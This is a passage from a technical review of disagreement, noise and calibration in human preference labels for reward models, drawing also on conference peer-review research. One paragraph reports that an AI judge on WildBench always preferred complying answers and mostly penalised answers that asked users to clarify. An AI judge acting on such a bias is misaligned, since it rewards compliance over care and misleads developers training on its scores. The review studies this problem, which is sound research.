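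Ethics flagging in the same experiment is a good example of an unclear task. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review, but many were unsure what deserved a flag. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. More reviewers per paper would have produced more flags without clarifying what a flag meant.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked authors to rank their own submissions. Co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers roughly a third of the time, compared with the half expected from random guessing. Careless reading is an unlikely explanation, because co-authors know their papers far better than any reviewer does. But some of the papers must have been close in quality, and people may favour the one they worked on most.

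### Why annotators disagree

The most detailed work on preference data is *Diverging Preferences*, which uses the individual labels from MultiPref and *HelpSteer2*. The researchers set aside disagreements in which nobody had more than a slight preference, which removed most near ties. They then read 100 remaining cases from each dataset and drew up a list of ten reasons for disagreement. Three of them independently applied the list to 50 new cases from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for *HelpSteer2*). A case could have several reasons, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

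| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
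| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most of these disagreements come from individual taste and unclear prompts rather than annotator error. More than 75% of the cases involved matters such as length, technical level or how to read a vague prompt. Even the "errors" row mostly covers flaws in the AI's answers, which some annotators missed and others may have noticed but minded less.

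This is good evidence that disagreement has recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence about the cause of any one label, because the reasons come from the researchers' own reading of each case. If one answer is much longer than the other, they may naturally cite length even when one annotator misread the question. Applying the same list of reasons to pairs on which everyone agreed would help, because those pairs presumably include long and short answers too.

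Firm disagreement on both sides is also less common than the headline figures suggest. Of 500 MultiPref test pairs, 178 had diverging preferences, but only 74 had annotators who significantly preferred opposite answers. For HelpSteer2, the counts were 147 and 69 out of 576 pairs. In the other diverging pairs, at least one annotator firmly preferred one answer, but those who favored the other did so only slightly. Some of these pairs could be near ties that one person felt strongly about.

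### A reward model for divided opinions

*Diverging Preferences* next tested whether standard reward models make less confident predictions when annotators disagree. It trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and measured the probability each model assigned to its higher-scored answer being preferred. For the model trained on MultiPref's majority labels, this probability averaged 79% when annotators largely agreed, 80% when they were divided, and 82% when they were divided and both sides felt strongly.

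This is partly to be expected, because a majority vote discards the split among annotators. But training on every individual label didn't fix it. The model's average confidence fell to 67%, 66% and 69%, so it was less confident about everything but not especially cautious about pairs that divided annotators. It was less confident (58%) about pairs that most annotators had called ties, so it had learned something about closeness but not to treat disagreement the same way.

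A single score has a further limitation. Two dull answers that everyone finds equally good should have a score gap of zero. So should two answers that half the annotators love and the other half hate, in opposite directions. The researchers therefore trained a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a spread of scores instead of one number. Answer A's reward follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$, and the difference between two answers is

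$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for the fact that a person tends to rate two similar answers alike. During training, the researchers set it in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B. The model thus predicts a probability for each label, and training brings these probabilities close to the shares of annotators who chose each label.

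Suppose two pairs of answers each have a mean difference of zero. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts 79% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20% ties, with 45% of people having a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers. A Bradley-Terry model would have to give both pairs the same gap.

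To find divided pairs, the researchers compared the gap between the means with the spreads, using

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B),$$

where a low value suggests division and $\lambda$ is a weight tuned on separate data. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the detector ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels to 0.615, a gain of 0.16. The new model was just as good at predicting which answer people preferred (66.4% against 66.3%).

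On *HelpSteer2* the same method reached 0.582. A different version reached 0.648, again about 0.16 above Bradley-Terry, but with accuracy two percentage points lower. This version predicts how many annotators will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

These are real improvements, but an AUROC of 0.615 still means that the detector gets the order wrong nearly four times in ten. Some of the 0.16 comes from baselines that did slightly worse than guessing. The spread also doesn't identify why people differ. People could label an answer carelessly because its claims are hard to check, and the model would learn a large $\sigma$ for it just as it would for a controversial one.

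The most immediate use may be choosing test questions. The researchers ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by AI judges, by how divisive the answers were likely to be. Among the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the AI judge preferred the complying answer every time. Eight prompts were vague. In six of those, a model asked the user to clarify, and the judge preferred the other answer five times. A developer who treated these scores as measures of quality would train models not to ask for clarification. The researchers leave training a language model on distributional rewards to future work.

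### What a noise detector can establish

Much other work starts from the opposite assumption, that each item has one true label and the rest is noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, is noisy. Their estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that trains a classifier on the labels, predicts each record's label with a version of the classifier that hasn't seen that record, and flags the record if the prediction confidently contradicts its label.

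For all three groups in the first table, such a detector's best prediction is always the long answer. It therefore flags the 30% of labels that favour the short one, even in the group where nobody made a mistake. If all annotators shared an error, such as believing a confident false claim, it would flag nothing. The flag rate measures how far the labels depart from what a model can predict, and the actual number of mistakes can be higher or lower.

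The 39% figure has a more specific problem, which is that Pan and colleagues score each answer separately instead of comparing two. They count 321,600 records in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training split, so each comparison probably became one "good" record and one "bad" one. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. The other datasets fit this explanation. SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, has a flag rate of 48%, while three datasets with ratings of individual answers have rates between 1% and 6%. Differences in how careful the annotators were seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

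Other methods give very different figures for the same dataset. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the HH-RLHF labels, then flipping the 25% that conflicted with its predictions. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looks for comparisons that contradict others with similar content. An arbitrator confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the flagged pairs, exposing 3,873 flawed records, or about 2.4% of the training split. Filters that examined one record at a time missed over 99% of these records. The 2.4% includes only contradictions the method could find, so the true share of mistakes could well be higher.

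Even a confirmed contradiction isn't necessarily a mistake. In some of the 3,873 records, annotators preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. That may be an error, but *Diverging Preferences* also includes whether to comply or refuse among its disagreements. HH-RLHF also combines comparisons collected under different instructions, some about helpfulness and some about harm, so two annotators could contradict each other even if both followed their instructions.

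Better training results are a stronger argument for these detectors. *RLTHF* reports that language models trained on the flipped labels did better overall than models trained on the originals, and concludes that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. That may be right, but flipping a minority's labels would also raise the win rate if the judge shares the majority's taste.

Pan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of their own method, which leaves out the records whose labels fit worst with those of similar texts. They took the three rating datasets with few flags, flipped 20% of the labels at random, and checked predictions against untouched test labels. Mean squared error was lower than with ordinary training, falling from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. This shows that the method copes with random mistakes, but not what it would do to a consistent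 minority, whose labels also conflict with those of similar texts. HH-RLHF wasn't among the test datasets.

Errors are easier to define when the data has a right answer built in. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, contains pairs of conversations in which one is supposed to have a planned flaw. Its human auditors start with the pairs that nearly all AI judges get wrong or that split them evenly, and mark each as clean, ambiguous or noise. If the planned flaw is missing, the label is wrong regardless of anyone's preferences, but most preference data has no planned flaw to check for.

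### Asking people to look again

Where no answer key exists, annotators can help identify errors by reviewing their own labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge, for 500 items, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still thought their own explanation made sense.

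The annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Of the 878 different labels across the items, 129 (15%) were errors by this definition. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, which eliminated about a third of the variation beyond a single label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so these shares won't hold for data in general.

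Rereading isn't a perfect test either. One annotator said that a newspaper insert priced at "5 or 6 cents" couldn't cost as much as $5, then rejected their own explanation in the second round. Two of the other three annotators thought it made sense. People can give up a reasonable view when they reread it, and seeing the others' explanations may have made that more likely.

The experiment also tested automatic detectors directly on natural errors, which is rare. Standard detectors were much worse than GPT-4 at finding the labels that annotators later withdrew, and GPT-4 was worse than people. In a follow-up, *EVADE* (2025), language models both wrote and checked the explanations, and they confirmed most of the labels that people had validated. But a model can't work out for itself whether a particular annotator really likes short answers, as it can whether one sentence follows from another.

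None of this was preference data, so it is an open question whether the procedure would work as well there. A simple test would have annotators give a reason for each choice and, a month later, review their own reasons before seeing anyone else's. The second round took Weber-Genzel's annotators about 15 hours each, on top of 26 for the first, so a developer would probably reserve it for pairs with strong disagreement.

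### Labels with no preference behind them

All of this assumes that annotators had a preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some didn't. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have had no opinion and to have answered only because they were asked.

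A response can be one of four kinds. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may be different next time. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread question. A genuine preference should stay the same after a delay or when the wording or order changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people contradict themselves by looking for cases where one person had rated nearly the same content twice on a 100-point scale. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version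 at 0.

In PRISM, 44 of the contradictions concerned exactly the same text. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. These shares are weaker evidence than the contradictions themselves, because the researchers classified cases largely by content, treating a response as a non-attitude if the text gave no plausible reason to care. That makes sense for "Hello", but it makes the finding that trivial content produces non-attitudes partly true by definition.

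A rating can also change because the person uses the scale differently on another day. Comparing two answers directly would cancel much of that drift, so the figures probably overstate how unstable pairwise choices are. Even so, chatbot users in the small study of repeated comparisons made the same choice only 68% of the time.

The most worrying claim is that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, which is why removing the most inconsistent people flipped so many majority verdicts. But the limits of the rating scale could explain at least part of this difference. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so severe raters will look consistent whether or not they judged more carefully. Filtering by consistency might then just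 select severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

They also accept that an unstable choice can carry information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible. The problem is choices that depend on wording or order, or on nothing at all. Letting annotators answer "no preference" is a simple first step. Survey researchers have found that adding a "don't know" option can change the results a lot.

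### Several acceptable answers

Forcing people to choose one answer can also make them appear to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to questions about local life and values. Three people marked each of three answers per prompt as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more people. Chua and colleagues argue that picking one winner hides this consensus. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

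The 79% is much less striking once one knows how generous the participants were. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each had tossed a coin weighted to land on "acceptable" 65% of the time, an answer would have won majority approval with probability

$$0.65^2(3-2\times 0.65)=0.72,$$

and the same formula applied to 0.72 gives an 81% chance that at least two of the three answers would have done so. With a stricter test, unanimous approval, chance predicts two or more such answers on about 18% of prompts, and the study found them on 21.5%. That small excess could easily be luck with 107 prompts. The result fits people who accept most answers at least as well as it fits a hidden consensus about which answers are valid.

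Participants accepted more than one answer on 70% of occasions, and a pairwise label comparing two accepted answers would have recorded one as the loser. That label can still be right, since people can accept two answers and clearly prefer one. But a Bradley-Terry model learns only the difference between the answers, not whether the loser was acceptable. A developer who needs to know that has to collect the information separately, for example by having annotators mark each answer as acceptable or not before choosing between them.

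## Correcting for strict and lenient judges

Two judges can hold the same opinion of an item and still give it different scores. A judge is linearly miscalibrated if

$$y_{ij} = a_j\,(f_i + \varepsilon_{ij}) + b_j.$$

This model extends the earlier score model by giving each judge a slope $a_j$ as well as an offset $b_j$. A judge with a slope of 0.5 reports a real difference of 20 points as 10. People can also distort a scale non-linearly, but most correction methods assume a straight line.

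### Subtracting each judge's average

The simplest correction subtracts each judge's mean score from all of that judge's scores. This works well when every judge scores a large random sample of the items, but not when one judge gets weaker items than another.

Suppose judge A rates three answers that deserve 40, 50 and 60 on a 100-point scale, judge B rates three that deserve 60, 70 and 80, and both give exactly the deserved scores. Subtracting each judge's mean (50 for A, 70 for B) turns both sets of scores into −10, 0 and 10. The answer worth 50 now has the same score as the one worth 70. If the answer worth 60 was the same for both judges, it now has a 10 from A and a −10 from B, even though they agreed on it. The correction treats A as stricter than B, when A only had weaker answers to rate.

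Comparing the judges' scores on the shared answer would have exposed the mistake. Both gave it 60, so neither is stricter. If B had given it 80, the 20-point gap would have been evidence that B is more lenient.

### Estimating judges and items together

A better method estimates every item's quality and every judge's offset at once. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, trace it to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed it for crop trials. With all slopes equal to 1, it chooses the values that minimise

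$$\sum_{(i,j)} (y_{ij} - f_i - b_j)^2,$$

summing over the scores that judges actually gave. At the minimum, each item's quality is the average of its scores after removing the judges' offsets, and each judge's offset is the average amount by which their scores exceed the estimated qualities of their items. A judge with weak items no longer looks strict, because the method compares each score with what other people thought of the same item.

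The scores don't determine the overall level of quality. Adding 5 to every item's quality and subtracting 5 from every judge's offset leaves the fit unchanged, so analysts usually make the offsets average zero. If the judges form two groups with no item in common, the same shift is possible within each group separately, and the data can't show whether one group is stricter or had worse items. MacKay and colleagues prove that the solution is unique exactly when a chain of shared items links all the judges. For example, judges A and C are comparable if each shares an item with judge B.

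One shared item is enough to link two judges, but it gives very little information about which is stricter. The difference between their scores on that item estimates the difference between their offsets with an error variance of $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the chance error. With the NeurIPS 2014 figure of $\sigma^2 = 1.27$, this error has a standard deviation of 1.6 points on a ten-point scale, while the real difference between two reviewers' offsets has a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

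MacKay and colleagues tested Fisher's method on simulated scores for 3,000 items on a 0–100 scale. With two judges per item, plain averages were off by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six judges per item with plain averaging, but only two or three with Fisher's method. The simulation favored calibration because each of the 15 judges scored at least 400 items, and the judges' offsets varied as much as the items' quality did. NeurIPS reviewers score about four papers each, and the standard deviation of their offsets is less than half that of the papers' quality.

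### How much of a correction to apply

A judge who has scored four items an average of 20 points too low may be strict, or may have scored them low by chance. Shrinkage applies only part of the 20-point correction, depending on how likely each explanation is.

Suppose true offsets vary around zero with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate $\hat b$ for one judge equals the true offset $b$ plus an independent error with variance $V$. If the correction is $w\hat b$, its expected squared error is

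$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\hat b - b)^2\big] = w^2 V + (1-w)^2\tau^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $wV = (1-w)\tau^2$, and therefore

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}.$$

Suppose a judge's scores are 20 points low on average, $\tau^2 = 100$, and each score has a chance error with variance 400. With four scores, $V = 400/4 = 100$, so $w = 0.5$ and the best correction is 10 points. The table shows how the correction changes with the number of scores.

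| Scores from the judge | $V$ | Weight | Correction | Squared error, full correction | Squared error, shrunk correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.20 | 4 points | 400 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.50 | 10 points | 100 | 50 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.80 | 16 points | 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.96 | 19 points | 4 | 3.8 |

Leaving the scores uncorrected gives an expected squared error of 100. With four scores, correcting by the full 20 points is therefore no better on average, and with one score the expected squared error is four times as large.

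The calculation assumes that the errors in a judge's scores are independent. Shrinkage doesn't prevent a wrong correction for a judge who always receives weak items, for example because they work in a weak field and nobody outside it scores the same papers. As that judge's scores accumulate, $V$ falls, the weight rises towards 1, and the method applies more of the wrong correction.

John Platt introduced a version of this correction at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, when he was an area chair in 2002, according to *Reviewer calibration for NIPS* (2014). The 2014 version treats paper qualities and reviewer offsets as draws from normal distributions, leaving only four numbers to estimate directly: the average score and the variances of quality, offsets and chance error. Two scores should be alike if they are for the same paper, because they share its quality, or from the same reviewer, because they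 share an offset. From this, the model calculates the most likely value of each score with the offset removed, which shrinks the corrections automatically. Area chairs saw the corrected scores next to the originals.

With the 2014 variances, the corrections had to be cautious. If the true quality of a reviewer's four papers were known, $V$ would be 1.27/4 and the weight 0.43. If the papers were known only to be a random sample, variation in their quality would add to the uncertainty and the weight would fall to 0.27. The real weight lies between the two, because other reviewers' scores give partial information about each paper. For a typical reviewer with four papers, the correction should therefore have removed between 27% and 43% of the apparent offset.

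### Correcting the slope as well

Roos, Rothe and Scheuermann, in *How to Calibrate the Scores of Biased Reviewers by Quadratic Programming*, also estimate the slopes. They turn the linear model round, so that each reviewer has a rule for converting scores back into quality, and choose the rules and qualities that minimise the total squared error:

$$\sum_{(i,j)} (p_j\,y_{ij} - q_j - f_i)^2, \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{a_j},\quad q_j = \frac{b_j}{a_j}.$$

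Roos and colleagues require the $p_j$ to average 1, because otherwise setting everything to zero would give a perfect but meaningless fit. They also set one reviewer's $q_j$ to zero to fix the overall level. The result is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that existing software can solve. Because the method assumes reviewers err independently, they recommend it only for scores given before discussion.

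Roos and colleagues invented an example in which five reviewers each rank their assigned papers correctly, but average scores put the nine papers in the wrong order. The fourth-best paper averages 0.68 and the third-best 0.63, so a conference with three places would accept the wrong one. Their quadratic program recovers the correct order. They also applied it to a real workshop, which had 21 reviewers and accepted 40 of its 57 submissions. Calibration would have replaced two of the 40 with rejected papers, but nobody knows whether those swaps would have been improvements.

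*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) shows when such a method can recover quality exactly. Least Square Calibration (LSC) looks for the item qualities and scoring rules that explain all the scores with the smallest total squared error in judges' perceptions of the items. It can assume that the scoring rules are linear, or only that they give better items higher scores.

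If a straight line relates two judges' scores and there is no random error, two shared answers with different scores are enough to convert one judge's scores to the other's scale. Suppose judge A gives two answers 40 and 60, and judge B gives them 50 and 90. The only line that fits makes B's score twice A's minus 30, so if B gives a third answer 70, A would have given it 50. If they had shared only one answer, infinitely many lines would fit, because one equation can't determine both a slope and an offset.

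The general condition comes from repeating this step:

1. Treat each judge as a group of one.
2. Merge any two groups that have at least two items in common.
3. Continue until no more groups can merge.

Tan and colleagues prove that LSC is guaranteed to recover all the qualities if and only if one of the final groups covers every item. The recovered qualities may differ from the true ones by a common shift and stretch, which doesn't affect the ranking. If the groups stop merging too early, the organisers can have someone in one group score two items from another group.

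Chance error weakens this guarantee considerably. Tan and colleagues simulated a conference in which 1,000 reviewers each scored five of 1,000 papers, and tested how well each method picked the best tenth. They also tested the methods on real homework from an algorithms course where students graded each other. There, the task was to pick the better half of the submissions for the first assignment, with teaching assistants' average scores treated as the truth.

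| Method | Simulation, no chance error | Simulation, some chance error | Real peer grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40.0% | 39.2% | 80.9% |
| Quadratic program | 97.1% | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| Bayesian model | 76.2% | 71.5% | 79.4% |
| LSC with straight lines | 100% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

LSC's advantage over plain averaging falls from 41 percentage points in the noisy simulation to 1.3 on real grades, and the other two methods do slightly worse than averaging. The shares in the last column aren't directly comparable with the rest, because picking the better half is easier than picking the best tenth. The simulation also had much less chance error than real reviews do. Its settings imply that two reviewers' opinions of a paper, before miscalibration, correlate at about 0.85, while the duplicate experiments at NeurIPS imply a correlation of less than 0.3 for single reviews.

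### The record in peer review

Calibration has disappointed conference organisers. Kuznetsov and colleagues write that calibration algorithms "have not performed well in practice". *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) quotes the program chair of ICML 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Neither source gives measurements. Ding and colleagues blame the small number of papers per reviewer, typically one to six. At IJCNN 2025, a large neural networks conference, 7,877 reviewers wrote 18,996 reviews, about 2.4 each, according to *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process* (2026).

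*Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) analyses scores from CCN 2023, a neuroscience conference where 589 reviewers scored 527 abstracts and each abstract had about nine reviews. Two reviewers' scores for the same abstract correlated at only 0.161. Four common normalisations, including subtracting each reviewer's mean and converting scores to ranks, all left the correlation below 0.19.

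The increase from 0.161 to 0.19 may be about as much as calibration could achieve. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would be equivalent to collecting about 22% more reviews, without taking any more of reviewers' time. The NeurIPS 2014 variances give a similar ceiling. Removing every reviewer's offset perfectly would lower the error variance of a score from 1.51 to 1.27, which is equivalent to 19% more reviews. Estimating the offsets from four scores per reviewer would achieve less, perhaps the equivalent of 5 to 7% more reviews on a new paper. Most disagreement between reviewers isn't about strictness, so correcting for strictness can't remove it. Zahorodnii and colleagues tested only simple normalisations, not the methods that use shared items.

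Calibration can also reveal who wrote a review. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a paper's only review is lukewarm, and everyone knows that one of the two possible reviewers is strict and the other isn't. If the conference accepts the paper anyway, readers can infer that the strict one reviewed it. Ding and colleagues show how to limit this by making some decisions partly random, but the conference then accepts the worse paper more often.

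### Equal scores in different fields

Strictness may also vary between groups of judges. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by research topic. Among papers with an average score near 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%.

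Xu and colleagues stress that the eight-to-one ratio is the largest they found and not typical. Choosing the extremes from 55 topics exaggerates the differences. With about 80 papers per topic and identical true acceptance rates, luck alone would put the highest topic at around 39% and the lowest at around 20%. Combining six years of data widens the gap further, because the score a paper needed for an even chance of acceptance fell between 2024 and 2026, which makes fast-growing topics look favoured. Within 2026, the median difference between two topics at a score near 5.0 was 6.2 percentage points, and some of that must be luck too. The strictest overall test, which allows for the paper's score and the year, gives a statistic of 180 where chance would average 146 (p = 0.028). The topic effect is probably real, but much smaller than eight to one suggests.

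The study doesn't show that papers with equal scores were equally good, or that area chairs treated some topics unfairly. If reviewers in one field are harsh, an area chair who accepts papers with lower scores there is correcting for it. The chair may also have read something in the reviews that the scores don't reflect. Xu and colleagues can't distinguish these cases from an unjustified preference for certain topics. They object that the conference uses one scale for everyone without checking that a given score means the same thing in each field.

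Checking this would require links between fields, just as comparing individual judges requires shared items. Xu and colleagues suggest having reviewers from different areas score some of the same papers. The problem should also arise in preference datasets if developers compare ratings across separate groups of specialists for code, science and each language, though this is an inference from ICLR.

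### Applying shrinkage to annotators

*PEBS* brings these methods to AI feedback. Its main test uses the ratings in PRISM, where each person has a stable identifier. The method has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everybody's comparisons. Here it was a version of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and it predicted 64% of choices correctly for people it hadn't seen.
2. For each annotator, fit a straight line that converts the reward model's scores into that person's ratings. The line has a slope and an offset.
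3. Shrink each person's slope and offset towards the average for all annotators, using the weight $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$.

To estimate $\tau^2$ for the slopes, the method takes the variance of the fitted slopes across people and subtracts the average $V$, since estimation error accounts for part of the spread. It does the same for the offsets. If either result is negative, it sets that $\tau^2$ to zero and gives everyone the average slope or offset.

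PRISM annotators mostly rated answers from their own conversations, so the method can't rely on shared items to compare them. Instead, it uses the reward model's estimates of how good each answer is. If the reward model overrates the kind of answer one annotator tends to see, that annotator will look strict, much as a judge assigned weak items does.

On held-out ratings from 1,394 annotators, the method lowered the root mean squared error by 8.58% compared with using the same line for every annotator.

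| Calibration | Error on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Most of the gain comes from fitting a separate line for each person. Shrinkage adds a little more, and matters most for people with few ratings. Without shrinkage, a personal line needed 20 ratings to do as well as the common line. With shrinkage, it did better from five ratings onwards, but was still worse with about three.

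Offsets matter far more than slopes. Shrinking only the offsets gave a 7.46% improvement, compared with 0.74% for shrinking only the slopes. The offset gain appears even when the reward model's scores are randomly shuffled, so the method mostly learns how high each person tends to rate. The improvement was smaller, at 5.88%, when the test ratings came from conversations not used for calibration. On PluriHarms, the harm-rating dataset, the improvement was 9.66%.

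Shrinkage disadvantages unusual people. It brought 72% of annotators closer to their true ratings but moved 28% further away. If members of a minority group give few ratings each, the method pulls them most strongly towards the majority's use of the scale. Correcting by group instead wouldn't help much, because gender was the only one of six demographic traits reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

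### Why calibration can't change pairwise accuracy

However much it improves predicted ratings, this kind of calibration can't make a reward model better at choosing between two answers. Let a reward model give A a higher score than B, so that $r_A > r_B$. For any slope $\alpha > 0$ and offset $\beta$,

$$(\alpha r_A + \beta) - (\alpha r_B + \beta) = \alpha\,(r_A - r_B) > 0.$$

Personal calibration with a positive slope preserves the order of an annotator's scores, so the best of several answers stays the best. On PRISM, accuracy was 68.34% both with and without personal calibration. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 annotators had one after shrinkage.

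Calibration can still change losses that depend on the size of the gap between two scores. It reduced the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out PRISM comparisons by 5.7% on average but barely changed it for the median pair. *PEBS* attributes the gain to a minority of annotators with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when one person judges both answers. Differences in slope are a more plausible explanation.

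The paper also describes training new language models on preference pairs relabelled with the calibrated reward. Accuracy on people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But when the same person judged both answers in a pair, the calibrated and uncalibrated rewards give the same label. The gain could therefore come from replacing noisy human labels with the reward model's predictions. Relabelling with the uncalibrated reward would show how much calibration contributed.

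### Where the method failed

On MultiPref's graded comparisons, the improvement was only 0.47%, far below the 18% predicted by a formula that had been accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four rating datasets. *PEBS* attributes the error to the formula's assumption of normally distributed variation, which doesn't suit a five-point preference scale. Comparing responses directly probably matters too, since it removes the offsets that produced most of the gain on PRISM.

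The method also failed badly with some base models, though the experiment didn't test it on individual human annotators. *HelpSteer2* doesn't release annotators' identities, so the experiment treated its five rating criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. When the researcher trained models to predict coherence, calibration lowered the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The two failing models gave nearly the same score to everything. This may explain the failures, because a slope is very hard to estimate when scores hardly vary, but the experiment didn't establish the cause. When the researcher trained the same models to predict verbosity instead, calibration lowered the error on coherence by about 42% for all of them.

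The results were steadier on human ratings, where three reward models all improved on both PRISM and PluriHarms. A developer should still check that a reward model's scores vary enough before fitting a slope to them.

### When calibration matters for a reward model

The algebra gives a fairly clear answer for linear miscalibration, assuming positive slopes.

| How the developer uses the scores | Effect of offsets | Effect of slopes |
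|---|---|---|
| One annotator picks the better of two answers | None | None |
| One annotator says how much better an answer is | None | Changes the reported gap |
| Averaging ratings from different annotators | Can change the order | Can change the order |
| Making a pair from two people's separate ratings | Can reverse the label | Can reverse the label |
| Comparing a score with a fixed cut-off | Can change the result | Can change the result |
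| Picking the best answer by one reward model's scores | None | None |
| Training a language model with a penalty for drifting | None | Same as changing the penalty |

The last row follows from the training objective. Halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty, while adding a constant changes nothing. *PEBS* reports a training run in which the original reward collapsed once the language model had drifted far enough, but the calibrated reward did not. Before crediting calibration, a developer would want to know whether a different penalty would have kept the original reward from collapsing.

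Correction helps most when different people rated the two answers in a pair. Suppose answer A deserves 60 but gets 40 from a judge who scores 20 points low, and answer B deserves 50 but gets 60 from a judge who scores 10 points high. The raw ratings rank B first. If the estimated offsets are right but each judge has given only four ratings, the weight of 0.5 from the earlier example removes half of each offset. The scores become 50 and 55, so B still ranks first. With 16 ratings each, the weight of 0.8 gives 56 and 52, and A ranks first.

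Developers could calibrate ratings better than conferences can, because annotators often judge far more items than reviewers do and a developer can choose which items annotators have in common. Every annotator could rate a small common set, mixed in with their ordinary work, and the developer would keep the identifiers needed to estimate offsets later. Peer review theory supports this design, but the *PEBS* experiments didn't test it on preference data. It wouldn't help developers who collect only direct comparisons.

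## Ratings, rankings and pairwise comparisons

A conference or developer can avoid having to correct each judge's scale by asking only which of two items is better. Comparisons remove some differences between judges, such as when one judge's 7 means the same as another's 5, but they leave other differences in place and discard information that scores contain.

### What a comparison cancels

Suppose annotator $j$ perceives answer $i$ as worth

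$$a_j f_i + b_j + e_{ij},$$

where the chance error $e_{ij}$ is equally large for everyone. As in the simpler score model, the offset $b_j$ cancels when the annotator compares A with B. With the same logistic assumption about the errors,

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(a_j\,(f_A - f_B)\big).$$

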